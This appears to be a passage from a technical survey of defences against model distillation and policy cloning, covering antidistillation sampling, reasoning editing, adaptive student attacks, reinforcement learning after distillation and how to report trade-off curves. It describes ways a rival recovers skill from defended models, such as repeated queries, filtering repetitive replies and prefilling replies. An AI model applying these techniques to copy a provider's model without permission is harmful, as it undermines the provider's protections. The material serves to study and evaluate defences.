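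The estimated saving is also optimistic. The calculation assumes that the battery loses no energy, and it leaves out the purchase price except for an allowance for wear. The 8 kWh battery starts the day half full, and none of the listed constraints requires it to end the day at that level, so it could supply up to 3.2 kWh that the calculation treats as free. A smaller battery protects privacy less. Halving the capacity to 4 kWh lowered the increase in power error on the British data from 107% to 60%, and the reduction in F1 from 79% to 42%.

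All six attackers had trained on ordinary readings. Zhang and Mustafa did not test attackers that adapt to the defence, which they leave for future work. Such an attacker could train on disguised readings and learn to recognise the ten patterns. It could also look for kettle-shaped dips, which appear when the battery discharges in a kettle's pattern while no kettle is on. Ordinary appliances do not produce these dips, so the dips would reveal when the battery was in use.

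## Altering a language model's answers so that copies learn less

An agent can often hide a private fact by leaving out details that its task does not need. A company that sells access to a language model can less easily protect the model's skill this way, because customers want to see the reasoning behind an answer, and rivals can use that reasoning to train their own models. Since 2025, researchers have proposed several ways to change the reasoning so that people can still use it but other models learn less from it.

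### Tokens as actions

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. This rule is a policy, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. As in other distillation, the owner's model is the teacher and the rival's copy is the student.

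The rival sends the teacher questions, collects the replies and trains the student to predict them token by token, which is behavioural cloning. Most studies then test both models on maths questions, usually from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a harder set from competitions. Teacher accuracy, the share of questions the defended teacher answers correctly, corresponds to the owner's return, and student accuracy corresponds to clone return.

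The general limit on randomised policies applies here too. A student that learned the defended teacher's probabilities exactly would answer as well as the defended teacher, much as a clone with memory matches a mixture of experts. The defences can work only because real students learn those probabilities imperfectly. In a typical test, the student is less than half the teacher's size and learns from about 5,000 replies. It also has some skill before it sees the replies, so its accuracy afterwards means little without its earlier score.

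### Antidistillation sampling

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed changing the teacher's choice of tokens while it writes. The owner does not know which model the rival will train, so a small model of the owner's own, the proxy, stands in for it. Antidistillation sampling (ADS) favours tokens that the teacher finds plausible but that would make the proxy worse at the task if it learned from them. It picks each token with a probability proportional to

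exp(log p(token) / τ + λ Δ(token)),

where p(token) is the teacher's own probability for the token. The temperature τ sets how random ordinary sampling is, Δ estimates the harm to the proxy, and λ is the strength of the defence. With λ = 0, the teacher writes as usual.

To calculate the harm directly, the owner would have to train the proxy a little on every token in the vocabulary and test it each time. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. Let θ be the proxy's parameters and g the gradient of its loss on the task, which is the direction of change that makes the proxy worse fastest. For a very small training step, the harm from learning a token is proportional to the inner product of g with the gradient of log p(token; θ), the proxy's log-probability for that token. The same number also measures how much more likely the token becomes when the proxy moves in the direction g. The owner can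 therefore make one slightly worse copy of the proxy in advance and compare the two at every step:

Δ(token) = [log p(token; θ + εg) − log p(token; θ)] / ε,

where ε is a small number, 0.0001 in the experiments. A token gets a bonus if the worse copy finds it more likely than the proxy does.

Suppose the teacher's next word would be "so" with probability 0.6 or "then" with probability 0.4, and that Δ is 0 for "so" and 5 for "then". With τ = 1 and λ = 0.1, the weight of "then" grows by a factor of e^0.5 = 1.65, and the probabilities become 0.48 and 0.52. A reader would not notice the change. A stray word with an original probability of 0.0001 would stay rare with a Δ of 5, but with a Δ of 100 its weight would grow by a factor of about 22,000, and it would become the most likely word. Such extreme values may explain why the method sometimes produces nonsense.

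In ADS, the strength λ does not limit the owner's loss as ρ does in CRoP. CRoP compares Q-values, whereas ADS uses only each token's probability under the teacher model, and a probable token can still introduce an error into a calculation. No value of λ guarantees a minimum accuracy, so the owner has to measure the accuracy that remains.

Savani and colleagues used a seven-billion-parameter teacher from the DeepSeek-R1 series, a proxy from the Qwen family and a student from the Llama family. They compared ADS with raising the temperature, which also makes replies worse for training. To push the student below the accuracy it had before training on any replies, they had to raise the temperature until the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. The teacher still scored 70% when ADS had the same effect on the student.

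### Retraining the teacher or editing its reasoning

Later methods try to protect the skill without lowering the teacher's accuracy. Defensive output generation (DOGe), from 2025, retrains the teacher's last layer so its predictions differ from those of proxy students. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) rewrites the teacher's reasoning after it is generated, without changing the teacher itself, and can also add a watermark.

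In July 2026, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-then-Edit*, took this second approach further with Skeleton-Guided Reasoning Editing (SGRE), which works as follows:

1. The teacher solves the problem normally.
2. A small language model reduces the reasoning to a skeleton, a list of abstract steps that records which steps depend on which.
3. A program merges neighbouring steps, which makes the structure coarser.
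4. The teacher turns the merged skeleton back into prose, with instructions to write densely and formally and to suppress intermediate results. The original answer goes at the end.

Li and colleagues compared the methods using the same teacher that Savani and colleagues used. The table lists the teacher's accuracy, then that of a three-billion-parameter Llama student. MMLU-Pro is a test of difficult questions from many subjects.

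| Defence | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7%, 66.3% | 73.2%, 15.7% | 50.8%, 30.1% |
| ADS | 71.7%, 28.4% | 56.5%, 10.1% | 33.8%, 19.4% |
| DOGe | 91.8%, 61.9% | 73.5%, 15.1% | 50.3%, 24.3% |
| SGRE | 90.7%, 19.0% | 73.2%, 8.7% | 50.8%, 9.0% |

ADS looks best on GSM8K, where the teacher lost 19 points and the student 38. On MATH the teacher lost 17 points and the student fewer than six, because the student started with a low score. ADS looks better on MATH when losses are measured as percentages of the original scores (23% for the teacher and 35% for the student), but on MMLU-Pro these percentages are almost equal, at 34% and 36%. DOGe barely lowered the teacher's scores but gave little protection on the two maths tests.

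By these figures SGRE is clearly the best method, since the student lost more than with ADS and the teacher lost nothing. A test with parts of the method removed suggests that most of the protection came from taking out detail and making the remainder harder to read. On GSM8K, the student scored 44.3% when it trained on the bare skeletons and 24.5% when the teacher rewrote them in dense prose without merging any steps. Merging steps as well lowered the score only to 19.0%.

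### What answer accuracy leaves out

SGRE copies the teacher's answer from the original reasoning to the edited version, so the editing cannot change teacher accuracy. The teacher would still score 90.7% on GSM8K if the editor replaced all the reasoning with unrelated text. That score is a fair measure of utility for a customer who wants only the answer, but a customer who wants to check the answer or learn the method needs the intermediate results that SGRE is designed to remove.

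Li and colleagues separately asked a language model to rate how natural the reasoning was, including its coherence and level of detail. The ratings fell by at most 6.2% with SGRE, compared with 27.2% to 46.8% with ADS. This is good evidence that SGRE's text reads smoothly, but weaker evidence that a person could follow the calculation, because a fluent paragraph can sound reasonable without containing the numbers a reader would need to check it.

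A method from April 2026 shows how far accuracy and usefulness can diverge. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, wanted a defence that an attacker would find hard to detect, since an attacker who can recognise altered reasoning can avoid training on it. Their method finds the sentences that later parts of the reasoning draw on most. It then deletes up to k sentences, starting with those in which the model expresses doubt, makes a plan or checks its work. The statement of the problem and the final answer always stay. Another language model scored the coherence, fluency and completeness of what was left:

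| Most sentences deleted | Quality on GSM8K | Quality on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.89 | 4.62 |
| 5 | 4.68 | 4.34 |
| 10 | 3.12 | 4.05 |
| 20 | 1.16 | 3.00 |
| 30 | 1.06 | 2.56 |

Teacher accuracy was 88.9% on GSM8K and 54.7% on MATH in every row, so a plot of teacher accuracy against student accuracy would show no loss of teacher accuracy at any setting. On GSM8K, raising the limit from 20 sentences to 30 removed only about 15 more tokens per reply, so most replies probably had no sentences left to delete. An owner who used that setting would be giving customers little more than the question and its answer.

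Whether an attacker can detect the edits also depends on what they look for. With five deletions, the vocabulary of the GSM8K replies stayed close to the original, much closer than with ADS. But Hartman and colleagues found that perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to another language model, rose to 1.6 times its original level with five deletions and 6.8 times with 30. With ADS, it fell slightly.

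In *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that some replies produced with ADS reached the correct answer through meaningless fragments or a sudden change of language. They call it "anti-distillation hacking" when the model stays accurate but its reasoning becomes useless. Their defence, CALA, trains a small add-on to the teacher in advance. The training penalises departures from the teacher's usual predictions, comparing only the most likely tokens at each step.

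In a blind check of 100 GSM8K replies, at about the same teacher accuracy, the reasoning was strictly valid in 36 of 50 replies with CALA and 31 of 50 with ADS, a difference that chance could easily explain. Even with CALA, more than a quarter of the replies contained faulty reasoning. The check did not include an undefended teacher, whose reasoning would also contain some errors, so it cannot show how many of the faults the defences caused.

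The way studies extract answers can hide further harm. Li and colleagues, following Savani and colleagues, added a prompt for the final answer to the end of each reply and graded what the model wrote next. This makes the scoring consistent, but a teacher can still get full marks when its reasoning turns into repetition and never reaches an answer without the prompt. Customers see only the original reply, so they would not get that answer.

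Opinions about the same text can differ too. Li and colleagues report that DOGe largely keeps the reasoning natural, whereas Hartman and colleagues show a DOGe reply to a school problem in which a savings account turns into a "vertical straight line". Their reason for leaving DOGe out of their comparison was instead that retraining a model on a narrow set of problems can make it forget other skills. A maths test would not detect that loss.

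Accuracy also doesn't measure computing time. In tests by Dao and colleagues, the teacher took 25.8 seconds to write a batch of replies with no defence, 31.5 seconds with CALA and 89.2 seconds with ADS, which also runs the proxy for every token. SGRE roughly doubles the time, because it processes each reply again.

### Budgets and interfaces

Most of these student scores describe a rival who asks each question once and trains on the replies exactly as they arrive. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), which defends a model by corrupting the style of its reasoning, notes that earlier studies mostly made this assumption and rarely tested attackers who adapt. In June 2026, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argued that nobody can say whether a defence works without first stating what the attacker can do. They describe an attacker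 by three things:

- The query budget is the total number of requests the attacker can send.
- The data budget is the number of different questions the attacker has.
- The interface profile covers what the attacker can send besides the question, what the provider does to the model's output, and what comes back.

Earlier work treated the number of questions an attacker has and the number of requests it can send as a single budget. They differ in practice because good new questions are expensive to write, whereas another request costs little more than the provider's fee. An attacker with 5,231 questions and a budget of 10,462 requests can send two requests per question. Work on the attacker's own computers doesn't count toward either budget, since the provider can't limit it.

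Libon and colleagues tested ADS with the same models as Savani and colleagues, and concentrated on settings at which the teacher kept an accuracy of at least 70% on GSM8K. In this range, by the original method of evaluation, the defence could reduce student accuracy by about 40% at a cost of about 20% of teacher accuracy. They then changed the attacker in small steps:

| Change to the attacker | Result for the student |
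|---|---|
| Same budgets and interface, but some free processing of the replies | Clearly higher accuracy, above that of an untrained student at every setting in the range |
| At least twice as many requests as questions | Almost full recovery at the three weakest settings |
| One more input option, which some commercial providers offer | About five points higher at every budget, with almost full recovery across the range at larger budgets |

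Full recovery means matching the accuracy of a student that learned from an undefended teacher. The same defence at the same setting might therefore reduce student accuracy by 40% or by a few per cent, depending on the number of requests. Libon and colleagues did not look for the strongest attack, so these results do not show the most a rival could learn.

They also suggest a way to choose a realistic query budget. A defence that makes the teacher less accurate forces honest customers to ask again when an answer is wrong, and a provider that allows them to do so must also allow the attacker to. If the teacher had a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, an honest customer would need an average of 1/0.7 = 1.43 requests per correct answer. With the same average accuracy but a success rate of 95% on half the questions and 45% on the other half, the customer would need 1.64, because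 the harder questions take more attempts. A stronger defence lowers these rates and so raises the budget the provider must allow. At the stronger settings in the range, students with this budget recovered almost completely.

Similar values of λ, the defence's setting, have given very different teacher accuracies in different studies. Libon and colleagues use values up to 0.107, and their teacher scores at least 70% across that range. Hartman and colleagues report 38.6% at λ = 0.08, with the same teacher and proxy on the same test. Different limits on reply length or different ways of extracting answers might account for the gap. Until someone explains it, λ is a poor guide to how much accuracy the teacher loses under ADS, and comparisons should use the teacher accuracy measured in each study.

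### A game between teacher and student

*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which the student adapts to the teacher's defence. The teacher moves first and may change its replies, but only within a limit on how far their probabilities drift from the original. The student then decides how much to learn from each reply, also within a limit. The student tries to maximise the value it gets, while the teacher tries to minimise it.

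If v is the value of a reply to a given student, the teacher's best response is to release each reply with a probability proportional to

p(reply) × exp(−λv),

where p is the original probability. Valuable replies become rarer, and λ again sets how much. The formula covers a family of defences that differ in how they estimate v. If v is the benefit of a small training step, the result is the principle behind ADS. Allouah and colleagues propose a cheaper estimate, the logarithm of how much more likely the reply is under the teacher than under a proxy student. The formula then becomes

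p(reply)^(1−γ) × q(reply)^γ,

where q is the proxy's probability and γ, between 0 and 1, is the strength. They call this defence Product-of-Experts (PoE), and in practice they apply the formula token by token. It makes the teacher write a little more like a weaker model, which has less to teach.

They tested both defences on a passive student, which treats all replies alike, and on an adaptive one, which had exactly the same replies and no extra requests. On GSM8K the results were:

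| Teacher | Teacher accuracy | Passive student | Adaptive student | Time to write replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| ADS | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| PoE | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

ADS lowers the owner's score by about five points. It lowers the rival's by 23 points if the student is passive, but by about five if the student is adaptive. The ranking of the defences also changes, though the difference between 52% and 49% is small for three training runs with standard errors of more than one point. On MATH, the passive student scored 9% under both defences and the adaptive student scored 13%, compared with 15% for a student of the undefended teacher.

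PoE also left the reasoning clearer than ADS did, according to a language model that rated how easily a reader could identify and check each step. The model gave more high scores to PoE on both tests. One person rated 30 of the same replies without knowing which teacher wrote them, and their scores differed from the model's by an average of 0.4 points on a five-point scale. This check was small, but few other studies compared their automatic judge with a human one. Allouah and colleagues used the same approach on trace rewriting and found that rewriting can reduce quality considerably.

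Other defences have had mixed results against students that adapt to them. When teacher accuracy was about 65%, Dao and colleagues' ordinary student scored 34.2% with CALA and 38.6% with ADS, so CALA was the better defence. An adaptive student scored 44.6% with CALA and 41.3% with ADS, which made CALA the worse one. At teacher accuracies of about 84% and 90%, CALA remained better than ADS even against the adaptive student. Each figure comes from a single run. Hartman and colleagues report that their sentence deletions withstood two adaptive attacks that helped students against ADS, but they designed both attacks themselves.

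### Training after distillation

A rival that wants the best possible model has no reason to stop training after distillation, and developers commonly follow distillation with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, September 2026) examines whether a defence's effect lasts through this further training.

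Javaheri and colleagues used ADS at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by a relative 10%, 30% and 86%. The teacher had 1.5 billion parameters and the student 0.5 billion. Straight after distillation, the students of defended teachers scored lower than the student of an undefended one, as earlier studies would predict. After reinforcement learning, the students from the 10% and 30% levels had almost caught up. They also did better than a model that had the same reinforcement learning but never saw the teacher's replies, so they had learned something useful even from the altered replies. Only the 86% level left a lasting deficit, which Javaheri and colleagues attribute to the teacher being very bad. They doubt that a provider would accept even the 10% loss of accuracy.

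One explanation is that student accuracy measures how reliably a student succeeds, while distillation mainly widens the range of problems it can solve at all. Researchers measure that range with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. A student that solves a problem in 5% of attempts will usually fail it on a single try, but in 64 independent attempts it would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁴ = 96%. Reinforcement learning can make those rare successes common. In Javaheri and colleagues' experiments without a defence, distillation raised pass@k for large k more than reinforcement learning did, while reinforcement learning usually raised ordinary accuracy more. Combining the two gave the highest accuracy. A defence can therefore make a student temporarily unreliable without removing much of what it learned.

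The test of ADS used one small student model and only mathematics problems. Both models came from the Qwen family, and Javaheri and colleagues warn that findings about reinforcement learning on some Qwen models do not carry over to others. Reinforcement learning is expensive and works best where a program can check the answers. A defence that disappears after such training could still deter a rival who cannot afford the training, or protect a skill such as legal advice, where answers are harder to check. Nobody has reported a test of either case.

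### Summaries in place of reasoning

The main commercial providers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, already use a simpler defence. They hide their models' full reasoning and show customers a summary along with the complete final answer. The summary does not affect answer accuracy, because the model writes it after reasoning as usual. However, Hartman and colleagues point out that a summary may leave out important logical steps or add claims that were not in the original reasoning.

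A rival can also learn from summaries. Allouah and colleagues trained passive students on summaries from commercial models and found that the students gained noticeable skill. Javaheri and colleagues also tested students after further training, first using an open model as the teacher so that they could compare summaries with the full reasoning. Straight after distillation, a student that learned from material based on the summaries did worse than one that learned from the full reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the two did essentially equally well on the two harder maths tests, and both did better than a student with no teacher. On GSM8K, the summaries sometimes made the student forget more of what it already knew.

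The results were similar for two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. A third, Gemini Flash 3.6, had no full reasoning to compare with. The students had at most three billion parameters, and none of the three teachers was its provider's most capable model, so the size of the effect for frontier models is unknown. Javaheri and colleagues told the providers about the results before publishing them.

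Javaheri and colleagues conclude that any defence applied to one reply at a time faces the same difficulty, since a reply that explains a proof to a researcher also explains it to a rival's model. Summaries can still keep passwords and other sensitive text in the hidden reasoning from reaching customers. To prevent copying, they recommend defences that look for patterns across many related requests. Such a defence would leave most honest replies unchanged, but it would harm honest customers whom it mistook for attackers, and neither teacher accuracy nor the quality of the reasoning would measure that harm.

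There is even less evidence for agents that use tools, because all of these experiments graded answers to test questions. An agent that searches a shop or edits a program also reveals its skill through its actions, and an editor that rewrites the reasoning afterwards cannot change actions already taken. Javaheri and colleagues expect summaries to leak skill here too, but they did not test this.

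## Whether one trade-off curve is a fair summary

Antidistillation sampling (ADS) limited a passive student's accuracy much more than an adaptive student's. A plot of teacher accuracy against student accuracy would therefore look very different depending on which student the experimenters trained. An owner who compared two defences using one such plot for each could easily choose the wrong defence.

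### The curve and the frontier

Let k be the defence setting, with k = 0 meaning no defence, and let U(k) be the owner's performance at that setting. The observer's success, S(k, a, b), also depends on the attack a and the budget b, such as the number of recordings. On one task, with one attack and one budget, the trade-off curve consists of the points

(U(k), S(k, a, b))

for every setting k. The owner wants U to be high and S to be low.

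This curve belongs to one defence. The frontier is the best that any defence could achieve. Let Π be the set of policies the owner could run, U(π) the performance of policy π, and S(π) the success of a fixed observer against it. The frontier is

F(u) = the lowest S(π) among all policies π in Π with U(π) ≥ u.

The frontier never falls as u rises. Suppose the delivery robot's owner lowers the minimum score from 90 to 80. Every policy that scores at least 90 also scores at least 80, so the owner keeps all the old options and may gain new ones. Adding options cannot raise the lowest value, so F(80) ≤ F(90). The same argument applies to any two minimums. The proof works only if the observer, the measure of success and the set Π stay the same.

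Similar reasoning applies to the observer's options. In the game studied by Allouah and colleagues, ε limits how far the teacher's replies may drift from the original, and ρ limits how selectively the student may learn from them. V(ε, ρ) measures how useful the replies are to the student when both sides play as well as they can. Increasing ε cannot raise V, because it gives the teacher more options, and increasing ρ cannot lower V, because it gives the student more. Even in this simple model the trade-off is a surface, with a separate curve for each ρ.

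If the secret is a destination, an owner can also reach points between two tested policies by choosing between them at random. Suppose one policy scores 100 and the best observer guesses the destination correctly on 90% of trips, while another scores 80 and the observer is right on 50%. If the robot secretly tosses a fair coin before each trip to choose a policy, it averages 90. An observer who knew the result of each toss would be right 70% of the time, and one who doesn't know it can't do better. Observer accuracy on the frontier at a score of 90 is therefore at most 70%. This argument assumes a new destination for each trip. It fails for cloning, because a rival might sort the recordings and train only on those of the higher-scoring policy.

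A measured curve may fall well short of the best achievable trade-off. Shi and colleagues' algorithm searches only memoryless policies and guarantees only a local optimum among them, although their example shows that policies with memory can hide more. Chirra and colleagues' deceptive algorithm, Max Misinformation, enforces a minimum return but maximises the anti-reward, not the observer's error. Lowering the minimum can never reduce the best achievable anti-reward, but it might still let an observer infer more about the true reward.

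### What a curve is good for

A trade-off curve allows defences to be compared even when their settings have no common unit. The strength λ of ADS and the temperature of ordinary sampling are different quantities, but each setting produces a teacher accuracy and a student accuracy. By plotting these, Savani and colleagues showed that raising the temperature was a much worse defence than ADS against the student they tested. One defence dominates another if the observer does no better against the first than against the second at any level of owner performance, and does worse at some. An owner can discard a dominated defence without deciding how much performance to trade for privacy.

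A few well-chosen points can serve the same purpose. Zhan and colleagues compared their ensemble with two sets of ordinary policies. They stopped training one set when it earned about as much as the ensemble, and its clone scored about 28 points more than the ensemble's clone. They stopped training the other set much earlier, when its clone did as badly as the ensemble's. An owner who ran a poor policy to get such a poor clone would therefore earn about 28 points less than with the ensemble.

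An owner can also use a curve to choose a setting that meets a requirement. If the robot must score at least 90, the owner picks the setting with the lowest observer success among the tested settings that meet this minimum.

### A stronger observer can reverse the order

Suppose the owner tests two defences, each at a setting that keeps the robot's score at 90. With "noisy turns", the robot sometimes takes a random turn that is nearly as good as its usual one. With "private reports", its route depends on traffic reports that the rival cannot see. The rival trains a clone on either 50 or 500 recorded shifts. These scores are invented:

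| Defence | Robot | Clone, 50 shifts | Clone, 500 shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90 | 98 |
| Noisy turns | 90 | 60 | 88 |
| Private reports | 90 | 72 | 78 |

Noisy turns is 12 points better than the other defence after 50 shifts but 10 points worse after 500. Random turns average out over more recordings, but the rival never gets the traffic reports that the other defence leaves out. Testing at a single budget would favour one defence without showing that the other might be better at a different budget.

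The right choice depends on what the owner knows about the rival. An owner who replaces the policy every 50 shifts should use noisy turns. One who wants to limit the damage in the worse of the two cases should use private reports. If the owner believes that the rival has only 50 recordings with probability q, noisy turns gives the lower expected clone score when

60q + 88(1 − q) < 72q + 78(1 − q),

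which means when q is above 45%.

ADS and Product-of-Experts (PoE) come close to such a reversal in the tests by Allouah and colleagues. ADS was clearly ahead against the passive student. Against the adaptive student it was 2.0 points behind, but that gap has a standard error of about 1.9. So the results show that ADS lost most or all of its lead, but not that PoE overtook it.

Allouah and colleagues' adaptive student also has an adjustable strength, η. It estimates the value v of each reply from how closely learning that reply would match an improvement on the task, then weights the reply in proportion to exp(ηv). When η = 0, it is the same as the passive student, and a larger η concentrates training on the replies it estimates to be most useful. A more capable rival could use this method and others, so they treat their leakage figures as a lower bound.

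Sometimes a much cruder change is enough. ADS often makes the teacher repeat itself, and Libon and colleagues improved their students' results by deleting the repeated passages. In the original tests, students at the stronger settings scored below their starting accuracy. That part of the curve was misleading anyway, because a rival whose model got worse after training on the replies could go back to the model it started with.

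Researchers who protect training data have had similar problems. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, re-examined five defences that came without formal guarantees. Earlier tests had used weak attacks and underestimated the leakage by a factor of about ten. Under stronger tests, none of the five could compete with DP-SGD, a standard method that adds noise during training, even when it was tuned for such high utility that its formal guarantee became meaningless. These results support testing a new defence against strong attacks and comparing it with a simple, well-tuned alternative. They do not rank any policy defence, because the tests measured whether an attacker could tell whose records were in the training data.

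### Different measures can give different orders

Two studies can use the same observer and still rank defences differently if they measure different aspects of its success. For example, a study that used action agreement would favour noisy turns more than one that used clone return. A change of scale alone can't reverse the ranking when both studies compare the defences at the same owner performance. If the clone scores 60 against one defence and 72 against another, converting both scores to percentages or subtracting a fixed baseline from both still leaves the first lower.

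The choice of measure for the owner's performance can even reverse the slope of the trade-off curve. In Rani's negotiation tests, adding noise made the buyer's budget harder to infer and raised the reported surplus, so privacy seemed to benefit the buyer. But the buyer saved less money when noise was added.

Some drawbacks of a defence don't appear on either axis. Allouah and colleagues recommend judging a defence by what adaptive students learn, the time the teacher takes and the quality of the teacher's reasoning. When they counted all three, no defence was best overall. An owner can safely discard a defence only if another is at least as good on every measure the owner cares about.

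### Flat, noisy and irregular curves

A flat curve can help an owner choose a setting. Against an observer who knows the exact action frequencies, strengthening maximum-entropy randomisation lowers return and hides nothing more about how the reward ranks policies, so the owner should choose the weakest setting or none. The same defence has a sloping curve when the observer has a limited number of recordings, so a flat curve for one recording budget is weak evidence about the curve for another.

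Noise is a harder problem, because a smooth curve can hide it. Allouah and colleagues drew smooth curves through results from three training runs at each setting, and showed standard errors alongside. On MATH, the passive student of the PoE teacher averaged 9.0%, with a standard error of 2.9 points. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the mean, so here it runs from zero to about 21%. The student of the undefended teacher scored 15.2%, well within that range. On GSM8K, the interval for the adaptive student of ADS runs from about 45% to 58%, and the undefended figure is 57%. These results are consistent with ADS giving no protection at that setting.

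A defence's setting may also fail to control the owner's performance, as with functional noise. A single curve through the averages may then not describe the agent the owner gets.

Curves can also rise and fall. Diversionary deception, for instance, misled the observer completely at one strength, but the observer recovered as the deception grew stronger. This doesn't contradict the proof about the frontier, because changing the setting replaces one policy with another and does not add to the owner's options. The owner can restore a monotone curve by choosing the most private tested setting that meets each minimum return.

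Choosing the best of several noisy results makes it look better than it is. Suppose five settings all meet the minimum and would all give the rival a clone score of 60, but each measurement has a standard deviation of 5. The lowest of the five measurements will average about 54. The owner should therefore test the chosen setting again with fresh runs.

### What an average over tasks can hide

In tests by Chirra and colleagues, the trajectory-based version of Max Misinformation hid the reward far better than maximum-entropy randomisation in Four Rooms, but worse in Cyber Security. Averaged over the two tasks, the correlation between the inferred and true rewards is 0.14 for Max Misinformation and 0.43 for randomisation. A network owner who relied on this average would choose Max Misinformation, even though it did worse in Cyber Security.

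The same problem arises within a task when some secrets are easier to infer than others. If a thief always recognises deliveries to the jeweller but never learns anything about the other 99 customers, the thief's average success rate is only 1%. Aerni and colleagues criticise earlier tests of training-data privacy for not measuring leakage from the most vulnerable records. A policy defence needs a similar check on the secret that matters most to the owner.

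### Exchange ratios

It is tempting to reduce a curve to one number, the observer's loss for each unit that the owner loses:

(S(0) − S(k)) / (U(0) − U(k)).

The ensemble of Zhan and colleagues cost the owner 7.24 steps. If a clone of the optimal policy would match its return of −9, the clone loses 35.27 steps, so the ratio is 4.9. For ADS, Libon and colleagues give a fall of about 40% in student accuracy for a fall of 20% in teacher accuracy, a ratio of 2. Other tests of ADS give quite different numbers:

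| Defence and observer | Owner's loss | Observer's loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, memoryless clone | 7.24 steps | 35.27 steps | 4.9 |
| ADS, original test | 20% | 40% | 2 |
| ADS, passive student of Allouah and colleagues | 5.1 points | 23 points | 4.5 |
| ADS, adaptive student | 5.1 points | 5.2 points | 1.0 |
| PoE, passive student | 5.6 points | 18 points | 3.2 |
| PoE, adaptive student | 5.6 points | 7.3 points | 1.3 |

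The ratios of 4.9 and 2 don't show that the ensemble is the better defence. The ratio of 4.9 applies only to a clone without memory. A rival with an exact copy of the ensemble would lose 7.24 steps, the same as the owner, so the ratio would be 1.

The ratio also depends on the unit of loss when the two starting scores differ. The ensemble and its clone start from the same score, so their ratio is 4.9 whether losses are measured in steps or as percentages of that score. The teacher and student start from 87% and 57%, so the ratio of 4.5 for ADS against the passive student rises to 6.9 when each loss is measured as a percentage of the starting score.

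A ratio also describes just one point on a curve, and it ignores how much the observer still gains. Suppose a weak setting lowers the robot's score by 1 point and the clone's from 98 to 88. The ratio is 10, but the rival still has a very good clone. A stronger setting that lowers the robot's score by 7 points and the clone's to 56 has a ratio of only 6, although it removes nearly everything the rival gained by watching. When the owner loses nothing, as in the skeleton-guided editing of a teacher's reasoning, the ratio is undefined. When the defended teacher happens to score slightly higher than the original, the ratio is negative even if the defence works.

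### Why tasks have different curves

*An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) reports an earlier comparison of differentially private training methods. On complex tasks, settings that reduced accuracy only slightly gave little effective privacy, and settings that gave strong privacy made the models useless. The paper concludes that researchers need to find out where good trade-offs are possible, instead of applying one defence everywhere. For policies, this depends largely on four properties of the task.

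The trade-off depends partly on how many actions are nearly equally good. On a regular street grid, there are 252 shortest routes to a customer five blocks east and five blocks north. A delivery robot can choose among them at random without losing time, so its owner can hide its habits with no loss of return. If the town has only one bridge, the robot has no choice about where to cross. Random routes still do little to protect the robot's skill, because a clone that copies any of the 252 arrives on time.

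The trade-off curve also depends on which secret the agent is hiding. Shi and colleagues tested two secrets in the same grid world, with the same sensors and minimum return. When the secret was whether the agent ended in a particular location, it preserved 89% of the possible uncertainty. When the secret was which of three places it had started from, it preserved 64%, or 1.01 bits out of a possible 1.58. The agent had to pass sensors on the way to its goal, and these revealed something about where it had started. By Fano's inequality, even the best observer would guess the starting place wrongly at least 23% of the time, compared with 67% for a blind guess.

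Rani warns that an observer could combine several negotiations by the same agent, which can make a good result from single negotiations irrelevant. The formulas suggest that if the agent negotiates five times with the same budget and always reaches the final round, where about half its offers equal the budget, there is about a 97% chance that its highest offer will equal the budget. A curve based on single negotiations would not show this.

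The observer and the honest user may need the same thing. If a rival can copy whatever policy the owner runs, the clone's return always equals the owner's. The trade-off curve is then a diagonal line, and the owner must give up one point of return to take one from the rival. At the other extreme, the secret has nothing to do with the task, and the owner can reduce the observer to blind guessing without hurting task performance. A shopping agent, for example, can leave out its user's health problems. Worked answers from a language model are close to the diagonal, because the explanation that helps a customer also helps train a student model.

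### A fuller report

A fairer summary keeps the curve but draws one for each level of observer strength. For every setting k and budget b, the tester runs several attacks and reports the most successful:

S*(k, b) = the highest S(k, a, b) among the tested attacks a.

The list should include the no-observation baseline, S₀, so that no point falls below it. The share of the value of watching that remains is

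(S*(k, b) − S₀) / (S*(0, b) − S₀).

Suppose a robot built without recordings scores 55 in the invented example. With noisy turns, the rival keeps 14% of the value of watching after 50 shifts and 77% after 500. With private reports, it keeps 49% and 53%. So noisy turns mostly delay copying, while private reports give protection that is weaker at first but lasts longer.

Drawing several curves also helps check the attacks. A rival with 500 recordings could ignore 450 of them, so the best attack with 500 can't do worse than the best attack with 50. If the measured curve for the larger budget lies below the other, the cause is either noise or a badly tuned attack. A worst-case curve for the deception tests of Chirra and colleagues would use the results of ordinary IRL, which did better than the two deception-aware observers.

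The choice of budgets needs a reason. Libon and colleagues suggest basing them on what a rival could afford compared with its next-best option, such as training a similar model from scratch, rather than on the size of a benchmark. They also recommend modelling the interface that the provider will actually offer, and repeating the tests whenever it changes. A small change can matter. The extra input option that helped their students let the attacker write the start of the teacher's reply, and Libon and colleagues used it only to add the word "First".

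Each point on the curve needs an interval on each axis, since the owner's return and the observer's success both vary between runs. Picking the highest of several noisy attack results overstates the observer's success, and picking the best of several defence settings understates it. A tester can avoid both errors by choosing the attack and the setting on one group of runs and measuring them on another.

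Testing five settings with three budgets, three attacks and five repeats requires training 225 clones. The tester can save work by first ruling out settings that the owner would never accept. The tester can then use an attack that needs little compute to find the promising settings, and reserve the strongest attacks for those.

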